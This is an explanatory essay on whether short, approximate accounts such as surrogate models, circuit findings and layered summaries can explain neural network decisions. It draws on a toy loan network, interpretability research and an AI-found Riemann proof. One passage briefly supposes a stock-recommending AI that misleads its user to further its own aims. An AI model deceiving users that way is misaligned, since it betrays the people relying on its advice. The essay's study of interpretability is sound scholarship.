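# Can a simplified, approximate account of an AI model's decision still explain it?

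## What there is to explain in a model's decision

Researchers in explainable AI try to find out why an AI model gives the outputs it gives, such as why a bank's model refuses a loan or why a language model answers a question as it does. Most of these models are neural networks, which reach an output by doing arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers. Nobody can follow that much arithmetic, so the explanations people use are far smaller than the model. An explanation may be one sentence, a short list of the factors that counted most, or a diagram with a dozen boxes. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a small and approximate account can still explain the decision. Some of the disagreement arises because people want different things explained and use the word "explanation" in several senses.

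### Weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. A single unit in a layer (a "neuron") multiplies each number it receives by a factor called a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies one further rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The weights are set by training. A program starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The numbers that the units compute from a given input are called activations. After training, the weights are fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

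Here is an invented network small enough to write out. It has two inputs, a loan applicant's yearly income $I$ and existing debt $D$, both in thousands of dollars, and two units:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\; D - 0.5\,I) \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\; 20 - I)$$

$$\text{score} = 10 - a_1 - 3a_2$$

The bank refuses the loan if the score is below zero. The factors 0.5 and 3 are weights, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are activations. The constants 20 and 10 also come from training and can count as weights here. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 35, $a_1$ is 15, $a_2$ is 0 and the score is −5, so the bank refuses the loan.

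Real networks do the same kind of thing on a much larger scale. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has released all the weights of its language model Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one), according to the company's report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its model card lists 93 layers. A person doing one multiplication per second, without stopping, would need about 3,300 years to do the multiplications for a single token.

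Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can read any number in the model, run it on any input, record every activation and repeat the run exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this with the position of a biologist who knows precisely which reactions occur in every cell. That knowledge would not be enough to understand the organism. They describe the gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the machinery that carries out the algorithm. Researchers know a neural network's machinery (matrix multiplications) almost completely but usually don't know its algorithm.

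A model's decision is hard to explain partly because nobody wrote the procedure that produces it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how developers design the rules of training, while the specific behaviour emerges as training adjusts billions of weights. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several distinct jobs, so a neuron's function can rarely be described briefly.

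### One decision, a class of decisions, the whole model

The small loan network already shows that "explain the model" can mean quite different things. Consider three applicants:

| Income | Debt | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 15 | 0 | −5 | refusal |
| 100 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 10 | loan |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −14 | refusal |

The applicant with an income of 40 asks why the bank refused, and gets this answer: the debt was too high, and at 30 or less the model would have approved the loan. That is correct, and the applicant can act on it. (Income is a difference-maker here too, meaning a factor whose change would have changed the outcome: with an income of 50, the same debt would have passed.)

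Now suppose a regulator asks how the model treats applicants in general, and the bank gives the same answer. That answer is wrong as a general rule. The applicant with an income of 100 has the same debt but gets the loan, and the applicant with an income of 12 is refused despite having no debt. The answer fails because of the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. That rule switches a unit on for some inputs and off for others, so different applicants in effect face different formulas. Without it, the network would reduce to one weighted sum, and the same factors would apply to everyone.

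An explanation can cover a class of decisions, rather than a single decision or the whole model. For example, for all applicants with an income of at least 20, the network refuses exactly when the debt is more than 10 plus half the income. This short rule covers a great many people, but it's wrong for the poorest applicants.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, similarly distinguish local accounts, which typically hold for a single decision, from global ones, which cover all possible inputs. They discuss surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the original, and warn that a local surrogate can mislead people who take it for a description of how the original model works. In the loan case, the sentence about debt is fine, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a question about other people.

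One account of a class of decisions comes from OpenAI. Its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections, and then looked for the parts responsible for simple tasks. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers found a handful of components that do this. Early in the network, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another tells single from double. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This account explains how the model closes strings but not what it does with the rest of a program, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of these models' computation remain uninterpreted.

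Explaining a model's behaviour one class at a time may not explain the whole model. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (a transformer is the type of network behind most language models) cites earlier findings that the same component can do different jobs on different inputs, so someone who knows a neuron's role in closing strings may know only one of its roles. The paper therefore tests whether individual weights are understandable across the full training data instead of for one behaviour at a time.

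### Explanation, record, prediction and justification

In the tradition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow, an explanation answers a "why" question. A good one shows why the outcome was to be expected. Its purpose is understanding, which in their view a person has when they grasp an accurate explanation. Someone who understands the loan refusal can work out what a smaller debt would have changed without running the model again, and may also be able to tell where the model is likely to go wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to grasp to understand a decision, and whether all of it has to be true.

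Every network's computation on a given input has a complete trace, but a record of what happened is not enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the trace even amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output, yet they don't count it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The loan network's trace comes close to an explanation, since it is three lines long and a reader sees at once that 15 is more than 10. For Kimi K3, the trace of a single token contains more than a hundred billion multiplications, and reading a few thousand of them would not show anyone why the model chose that word.

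Good predictions can also come without an explanation. A clerk who notices that the bank's model refuses nearly everyone from one postcode can forecast refusals quite well, even though the model never receives a postcode, because people there tend to have low incomes and large debts. But the clerk's rule would wrongly predict that moving to another postcode, with nothing else changed, could alter an applicant's result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to the prophecies of an oracle. Their example is an AI that recommends a stock. Its past successes give the user some reason to buy, but that reason has nothing to do with the company's business, and it offers little protection if the AI is trying to mislead the user to further its own aims.

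A justification concerns whether the decision was right. The bank might justify the refusal by arguing that people with such debts often fail to repay. That argument could be sound even if the model refused for a completely different reason, but then it would explain nothing about the model. A good explanation can also show that a decision was indefensible, for instance if the model refused because of the applicant's surname. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise point out that local explanations are not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy or acceptable.

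### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers call an account "faithful" when it fits the model in either of two ways. Behavioural faithfulness is how closely the account's outputs match the model's. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the steps in the account match the steps by which the model reaches its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw this distinction, but call the second kind "explanatory faithfulness".

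Two short programs show how an account can be right about a program's behaviour but wrong about its mechanism. Both compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. One adds the numbers in turn, so for $n = 4$ its running total is 1, 3, 6 and then 10. The other multiplies $n$ by $n + 1$ and halves the result, so it computes 20 and then 10. Describing the multiplying program as keeping a running total correctly predicts its output for every positive whole number, but the description is false because the program never computes the 3 or the 6. The two programs' outputs differ on unusual inputs such as $n = -3$, where the adding program has nothing to add and returns 0, while the multiplying program returns 3.

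The same thing could easily happen with a trained model. A model could close strings by copying the opening mark, as OpenAI describes. It could also count the single quotes so far on the line, then close with a single quote if the count is odd and a double quote if it is even. On lines with just one string and no apostrophes, both methods always produce the same mark, so no number of such lines can show which one the model uses. On a line that opens with a double quote and contains the word "don't", counting produces the wrong mark. OpenAI's evidence for copying includes experiments on the model's internals as well as its outputs. When the researchers removed the rest of the model, the few components they had found still did the task, and when they deleted the connections between those components, the model failed.

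More varied tests would help, but only up to a point. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{52}$ possible ten-token inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an account of behaviour alone must either leave out large regions of the possible inputs or group them coarsely, and that either way it probably won't be good enough for inputs unlike those already tested.

Both meanings of faithfulness are in current use, often without an adjective to tell them apart. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the behavioural meaning, by which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. To test this, an observer guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question with and without the explanation, and the explanation passes if it improves the guesses. An explanation that the model counts quotes would pass such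 a test on lines without apostrophes, even if the model in fact copies. It would fail by the standard of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), where an explanation is faithful if it gives an internal state the role that state actually plays in producing the output.

Even the behavioural measures differ in what they measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts a broad class of them by which comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. The only information these measures use about the model is its scores on the original and comparison inputs, so a high value on any of them doesn't show which internal steps produced those scores.

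Neither kind of faithfulness guarantees that the model is right about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that predict a natural phenomenon perfectly, one of which does so through a structure that the phenomenon doesn't share. A faithful explanation of that model reports its structure correctly, but a scientist who assumes the phenomenon has the same structure will be wrong. Similarly, the loan network may really compare debt with half of income, but this is no evidence that real borrowers default according to that rule.

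Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic faithfulness formally. An account $E$ of a model $M$ is faithful over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that, at each layer $i$, the intermediate activations $s_i$ given by $E$ closely match the model's own activations $x_i$. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the inputs. A researcher would test it by checking whether the account predicts the activations at each layer, and whether deliberately changing some of them has the effects the account implies.

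The definition assumes something definite inside the model for an account to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, since it would be a miracle if a network did so well on new inputs without having learned real structure. They grant that in some cases a model may just have memorised answers or may rely on a set of faulty rules of thumb. The larger difficulty is probably that the definition, read literally, requires a match at every layer, and a three-step account of Kimi K3 can't supply the activations of 93 layers. Either an account that a person can follow will always fall short of full mechanistic faithfulness for a model of that size, or a match between steps has to mean something looser, where one step in the account may stand for many layers.

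## The argument that a graspable account must lose the explanation

Some critics doubt that any account short enough for a person to follow could explain what a model of Kimi K3's size does. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends on far more information than a person can hold in mind.
2. People can grasp an account only if it is small enough to hold in mind.
3. So a graspable account gets some of the model's behaviour wrong.
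4. What the account loses is part of what makes an account an explanation.

Therefore no graspable account explains the model's behaviour.

Much of this argument comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which attacks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network does a task from its neurons and connections. They suggest that the difficulty may result from a mismatch in size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits into a person's short-term memory is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than a billion times the size of that paragraph.

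Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by picking out its core features, but they argue that this loses the long tail of edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. They think that much of a model's complexity is there to handle these cases, and that the risks often arise there too. In the loan network, for example, the short rule that compares debt with income fails for the poorest applicants, who are the people a regulator looking for unfair treatment would want to know about.

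The essay also lists failures in practice. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT, and found an apparent pattern. In a different set of sentences, the neuron responded most strongly to ones that didn't fit the pattern. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handle one particular task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. These cases are good evidence that short accounts often fail outside the examples that suggested them, but they don't show that every short account must fail.

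Hendrycks and Hiscott stop short of concluding that no graspable account can explain a model's decision. They want researchers to study models at a higher level, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule, and they favour methods that read and alter patterns of activity across many neurons. So they must think that some accounts can leave out most of the detail and still be worth having. They also report that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. If so, the behaviour depends on less information than the model's file contains, though surely still more than anyone could hold in mind.

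### Would a short explanation make the model unnecessary?

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a further reason to doubt that a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour. If it could, engineers could probably make the model far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed a network that recognises pedestrians. When people ask why the network detected a pedestrian in an image, Hinton's answer is that if there were any simple rules for deciding this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

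The argument is mostly right about accounts of all of a network's behaviour. If a paragraph specified the network's output for every possible image, a programmer could turn it into a short program that replaced the network. People tried for decades to write such programs and didn't get far, so there are probably no such simple rules, though some could exist that no one has found.

But Hinton starts with a question about one image and answers it with a point about rules for all images. Suppose the network detected a pedestrian in one photograph because of a pair of legs below a coat, and would have given a different answer if someone had painted out the legs. That one-sentence account could well be true, yet nobody could build a pedestrian detector from it. Similarly, the applicant with an income of 40 learns that a debt of 30 or less would have got the loan, but the bank still needs its model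 to decide about everyone else.

Short accounts of single decisions don't add up to a short account of the model, either. Even if there were a one-sentence account of Kimi K3's response to each of the $10^{52}$ possible ten-token inputs, the list of sentences would be far longer than the weights. Accounts of a class of decisions fall between accounts of a single decision and accounts of the whole model. The debt rule could replace the loan network for applicants with an income of at least 20, but this is no objection to the rule, because the bank would still need the network for poorer applicants.

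Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns a similar idea into a proof by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, there would be a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on all inputs. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program that AI researchers built in the 1980s by writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist.

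This argument generalises too quickly from the expert systems that people built to every possible set of rules. Interviews with specialists didn't yield rules as good as a language model, but that doesn't show that no such rules exist. A network's own arithmetic is a set of rules that reproduces its behaviour perfectly, and a person can read them one at a time, though there are far too many to grasp as a whole.

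Cheng would reply that the obstacle is structural rather than quantitative, because rules are discrete while a network's variables are continuous and all depend on one another. That seems wrong as a general claim, since the loan network's variables are also continuous and three lines describe it exactly. In any case, Cheng's argument is about complete explanations that cover all inputs, and Cheng grants that local and approximate findings about a network's parts have scientific and safety value.

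### Processes without a shortcut

Another argument for premise 3 depends on the number of steps in a computation. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find out how they end than to go through all the steps. A planet's orbit is reducible, since an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a hundred years without following it day by day. The usual examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, but some produce patterns that look random.

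The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many of these systems are irreducible. He extends the argument to trained models in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). In one experiment, he replaced the neural network with a grid of cells, each of which follows one of two rules. He trained the grid to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps by switching the rule of one random cell at a time and keeping each switch unless it made the result worse. The procedure reached the goal easily, but most of the solutions were complicated patterns with no recognisable mechanism that just happened to last 50 steps.

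Wolfram thinks that anyone can trace the steps of a trained machine learning system, but that in most cases there will be no "global human-level explanation" of why those steps lead to the right result. He also thinks the system would lose much of its power if developers allowed only understandable computations.

The same experiment shows that a task can have a simple solution while the trained system uses a complicated one. Wolfram points out that the 50-step task can be solved by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but random switching normally doesn't find this solution. A person who knew the simple solution could replace the system without being able to explain it, which complicates the idea that a short explanation would make a large model unnecessary.

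It is unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Wolfram expects the computations in trained systems to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's account of how a model closes strings shows that training can also produce a mechanism people recognise, at least in a network with few connections. Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where shorter descriptions work. It is an open question whether those pockets match anything people want to know about a model.

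Two physicists had already looked for such shorter descriptions in cellular automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2003), grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule that the blocks obey. They required an exact match:

$$C\big(f_A^{\,Tt}(a)\big) = f_B^{\,t}\big(C(a)\big)$$

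Here $a$ is the starting row, $f_A$ is the original rule, $f_B$ is the rule for blocks, and $C$ turns a row of cells into a row of blocks. Each step of the block rule covers $T$ steps of the original. The equation requires that running the original rule and then grouping the cells gives the same result as grouping them first and then running the block rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found block rules for 240 of the 256 automata. One of them, rule 146, produces seemingly random patterns. They grouped its cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow a very simple rule: a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. A solid run of 1s therefore shrinks steadily from both ends, so it's easy to work out when it will vanish. This description leaves out everything smaller than a block, but nothing in it is false. Premise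 3 doesn't allow for an account that is incomplete without being wrong.

The result is weaker than it may sound, since many of the block rules are as complicated as the originals, and nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. The predictable block description they found for rule 110 amounts to the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row.

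Even a trivial fact about rule 110, such as the absence of the sequence 01010 from its millionth row, has an explanation. A cell becomes 0 only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 000, and a short check shows that no row can produce 01010. That explains the absence completely, although there is no quick way to find out what else the millionth row contains. Irreducibility therefore rules out a short account that answers every question about a process, but some questions can still have short, exact answers. A refused loan applicant also already knows the outcome, and so doesn't need to compute it faster than the model did.

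### The account that leaves nothing out

If losing information spoils an explanation, the best explanation of a decision should be the complete trace of the model's computation, which loses nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and assess it in *Evaluating Explanations* against a list of virtues that philosophers of science look for in a theory.

The trace passes their test for a valid mechanistic explanation. It describes the model itself, refers to things that really exist in the model, leads from cause to effect without a gap, and makes claims that an experiment could refute. It is also perfectly accurate. But it does badly on the three virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider most important for a good explanation:

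- **Simplicity.** The trace doesn't compress the model at all.
- **Fruitfulness.** It gives no new predictions beyond the computation it records.
- **Being hard to vary.** In a good explanation every detail matters, so changing one would spoil it. In a network, a small change to a single weight usually makes no difference to performance.

Some of the trace's faults would remain even for a reader with unlimited memory, who would know every number but still have to work out which ones mattered. This counts against one possible defence of the four premises, that the trace fails only because nobody can hold it in mind. On that view, large models have no explanations at all, because people can't grasp a large account and a small one loses too much.

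The loan network's trace is short enough to show the problem. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 35, it contains $a_1 = 15$ and a score of −5. With a debt of 36, those numbers would have been 16 and −6, and the bank would still have refused. An account that gives only the limit of 30 loses the exact values, and the applicant is better off without them. So losing information can improve an explanation, and premise 4 can't be true of every loss. (Small size isn't enough either. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a compressed zip file isn't obviously any easier to understand than the original.)

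How much loss is acceptable also depends on what the account is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a very precise explanation, whereas a rougher one might be enough for monitoring or steering a model. The point about edge cases is strongest when an engineer wants to know where a model will fail, because the engineer needs those cases. But the debt rule's mistake about an income of 12 is irrelevant to why the bank refused someone with an income of 40. Premise 4 would have to hold for both questions to show that no graspable account explains anything.

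### Where the premises face their tests

The next section tests premise 2 by examining what it takes to grasp an account, and whether a person must hold all of it in mind at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put forward an opposing conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", but don't argue that it is true. In its strong form, the principle is that people could understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids.

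Premises 1 and 3 are partly mathematical, and the section on compression examines theorems about how much a shorter description must get wrong. The next two sections cover premise 4, first whether an explanation needs more than the factors that made the difference, and then whether it can contain false statements. The sections on surrogate models, smaller causal models and tools for reading language models test premises 3 and 4 on accounts now in use. They begin with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models must be wrong.

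## What it takes to grasp an account, and whether it must be grasped all at once

Premise 2 of the argument is that people can grasp an account only if it is small enough to hold in mind. Whether this is true depends on what "hold in mind" means. It could mean attending to the whole account at once, or working through it a piece at a time with the help of notes. Many people understand chemistry without being able to attend to a whole chemistry textbook at once.

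### Simulatability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model "simulatable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton suggests that the person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person could easily do this for the loan network, but would need 3,300 years per token for Kimi K3.

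A person can sometimes calculate a model's output without being able to grasp the whole model at once, as decision trees show. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A full tree that is 20 questions deep has about a million endpoints, so nobody could take it in, but each prediction takes only 20 easy steps. Lipton therefore suggests that one might measure a model's size separately from the work each prediction requires. He also concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use simulatability as a standard. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

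Someone can follow every step of a calculation and understand very little. A clerk who knows nothing about lending could correctly calculate −5 for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 35, yet have no idea which debt would have passed or whether a higher income would have helped. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested these abilities separately in a survey, where people had to give the output of a formula in some questions and describe how it behaves when one variable changes within a range in others. Being able to answer questions about changes is closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by understanding.

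How much a person can hold in mind depends on what they already know. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then put about sixteen pieces back in the right places. A beginner managed about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. The usual interpretation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces instead of single ones. If so, Hendrycks and Hiscott's limit of one short paragraph is less strict than it looks, because each word can stand for a lot that the reader has already learned. But people have had centuries to develop concepts for chess, and they have very few for the inside of a neural network.

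### Descartes on long deductions

René Descartes discussed the same problem in the 1620s, in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. Suppose a person works out how quantity A relates to quantity B, then how B relates to C, C to D, and D to E. They still don't see how A relates to E, and can't unless they remember all four results. In Rule 7, Descartes advises them to run through the whole series several times in one continuous movement of thought, until they can pass from the first relation to the last so quickly that they hardly rely on memory and seem to see the whole at once.

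Descartes thought that people can know the conclusion before they reach this state. In Rule 3 he compares a deduction to a long chain. A person can know that the last link connects to the first without taking in all the links at once, as long as they have gone over the links one by one and remember that each connects to its neighbours. Going step by step is therefore enough for certainty. Running through the steps repeatedly reduces the reliance on memory and, in Descartes's view, also enlarges the mind's capacity.

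This advice works for an argument with four steps, and perhaps for one with forty, but not for one so long that a person would forget the beginning before reaching the end. Mathematicians now have proofs that long.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer checked in more than 1,000 hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning a mathematician can look it over and verify it. No mathematician could do this for the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem means accepting a kind of experiment as evidence in mathematics.

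Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveying is just the way people find out whether they have a proof. If they have some other reliable way to find out, its length doesn't make the proof any worse. O. Bradley Bassler later called a proof locally surveyable if people can check each of its steps in some order, and globally surveyable if they can comprehend it as a whole. Teller's reply deals well with local surveyability, since machines can take over the checking, but it doesn't help anyone comprehend the proof as a whole.

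The disagreement became much sharper in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading one line every ten seconds, day and night, would take a person more than five years. A version in ordinary mathematical prose is about 60,000 pages long, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

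The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, after several independent programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. One checker verified the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

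Yet mathematicians could not immediately explain the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something essential is missing. Historically, they say, mathematicians have been able to grasp and share a proof, and anyone who follows it has a reason to believe the theorem without having to trust other people. They are right that the Lean code doesn't provide this. But it seems wrong to conclude that the theorem is any less proved, because surveying a proof was, as Teller pointed out, a way to check it, and the checkers have done that.

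The checkers established that each line follows from earlier ones. A reader can verify any line and still not know which lines matter, as with the complete trace of a neural network.

Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds per line, a person could read it in five working weeks, but understanding a line of Lean usually takes far longer, so even this version is too long for Descartes's exercise. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition, which is about four times as long.

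### Accounts in layers

If no one can survey the whole proof, people might still understand it through a series of short accounts at different levels of detail. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) attempts this with a three-sentence summary, then a map of 14 components, and then links from the steps to the relevant lines of Lean.

The summary is roughly that the proof establishes a limit on how large certain sums over the prime numbers can become. Fairly standard analysis uses this limit to show that the function has no zeros in a certain region, and a symmetry of the function then gives the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who stops there has still learned that nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing the limit. The guide also marks which steps a computer has checked in isolation. These include the step from the limit to the hypothesis, so a reader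 can rely on that step before learning how the proof establishes the limit.

This is the best argument for reading an account in layers. Each layer is small enough to run through in Descartes's way, however large the whole account is, and readers only have to go deeper where their question requires it. Programmers get to know large programs in much the same way. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes the kind of system for which this works. The parts within each component interact strongly, but the components interact only weakly with one another, so a person can study one component while ignoring most of the detail in the rest. Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure might largely escape people's understanding.

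Trained networks could well be systems of that awkward kind. Even in a model that is just a weighted sum, the meaning of one part can depend on the others. Lipton's example is a model that predicts the risk of flu. Its weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives information about old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Someone who sees only a positive weight could easily conclude that vaccination causes flu. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that even when every part of a model has an explanation, a person can simulate the model only if it is also self-contained enough to reason about as a whole.

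Small errors also add up across an account. Suppose an account of a network has 14 components, each right for 95% of inputs, with independent errors. All 14 are then right for only about 49% of inputs. The layered guide to the Riemann proof doesn't have this problem, because the code underneath it is exact and a computer has checked how everything fits together. Researchers have no such checker for their accounts of neural networks. The closest equivalent is to intervene on the network and check whether it responds as the account predicts, as OpenAI did with the components that close strings.

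Layers can have gaps, too. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and the inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress. For now, readers can follow how the inequality leads to the theorem, but have to trust the Lean code for the hardest part.

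### What is lost if nobody holds the whole

The loan network is small enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose two analysts divide it between them. One studies $a_1$ and finds that it causes a refusal by itself when it is above 10. The other studies $a_2$ and finds that it causes a refusal by itself when the applicant's income is below about 16.7. Both are correct. Then someone with an income of 18 and a debt of 15 applies:

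$$a_1 = 15 - 9 = 6 \qquad 3a_2 = 3 \times 2 = 6 \qquad \text{score} = 10 - 6 - 6 = -2$$

Neither analyst expects a refusal, but the bank refuses. The refusal comes from the two penalties together, and neither analyst was looking at both.

The analysts could have avoided this mistake without learning each other's work in detail, as long as they knew that the network subtracts both penalties from the same 10. So someone has to grasp how the parts combine, but doesn't have to grasp everything inside each part. Whether this helps with a large network depends on how simple the combination is. It is one subtraction in the loan network, but in a network with 93 layers it could be most of what there is to explain.

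People who divide up an account also have to trust one another. This is normal in science and engineering, but a flaw can go unnoticed because each person assumes that someone else has checked for it. The risk is greatest for questions about the whole model, such as whether any input would make it help with an attack, which nobody can answer from an account of one component.

Premise 2 therefore seems roughly true of whatever a person reads at one time, but false of an account as a whole. According to premise 3, a graspable account must get something wrong because it is small. But a layered account can be graspable and still be very large, which is a problem for the original argument. A critic could instead make the weaker claim that people can't grasp a network whose parts don't separate. That may be true, but the critic would have to show it for each network, and it gives no reason to think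 that a single decision lacks a short explanation.

### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of whether they have grasped an account. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil provided the classic evidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). In their first study, 16 graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, mostly devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then wrote the most detailed explanation they could for four of the items. They rated their understanding again after writing the explanations, after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and after reading an expert's description. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth.

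The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. In later studies, people judged fairly accurately how well they knew the plots of films or procedures such as baking. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that one cause of the illusion is a confusion between levels, in which someone who knows what a part is for feels that they also know how it works. Layered accounts clearly risk causing the same confusion. A reader of the three-sentence summary of the Riemann proof may feel that they know roughly how the proof goes when they couldn't reconstruct any of it.

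The fall in ratings does not precisely measure what a person fails to understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people's ratings of their own understanding also fall after they explain an unrelated phenomenon, so trying to explain one thing may simply make people more modest in general.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave people without technical training explanations showing how much each factor had contributed to a single prediction, and left them to work out how the model behaves in general. One study had 40 participants and another had 107. The participants became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that a sense of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding,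 and that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion.

### Do short and complete accounts help users?

Other experiments tested what people could do with an explanation, which is better evidence than how they felt about it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, gave 17 people explanations of a system that recommends music. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of it they described). The researchers made an explanation less sound by describing a simpler model than the one that chose the songs.

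Completeness mattered more than soundness for how well the participants understood the system. More complete explanations also made them think that paying attention was worth the effort. Very low soundness made the task more mentally demanding and made the participants lose trust in the explanations. The study split 17 people among several versions, so these results are suggestive at best, but they are some evidence against the idea that a shorter explanation is always easier to use.

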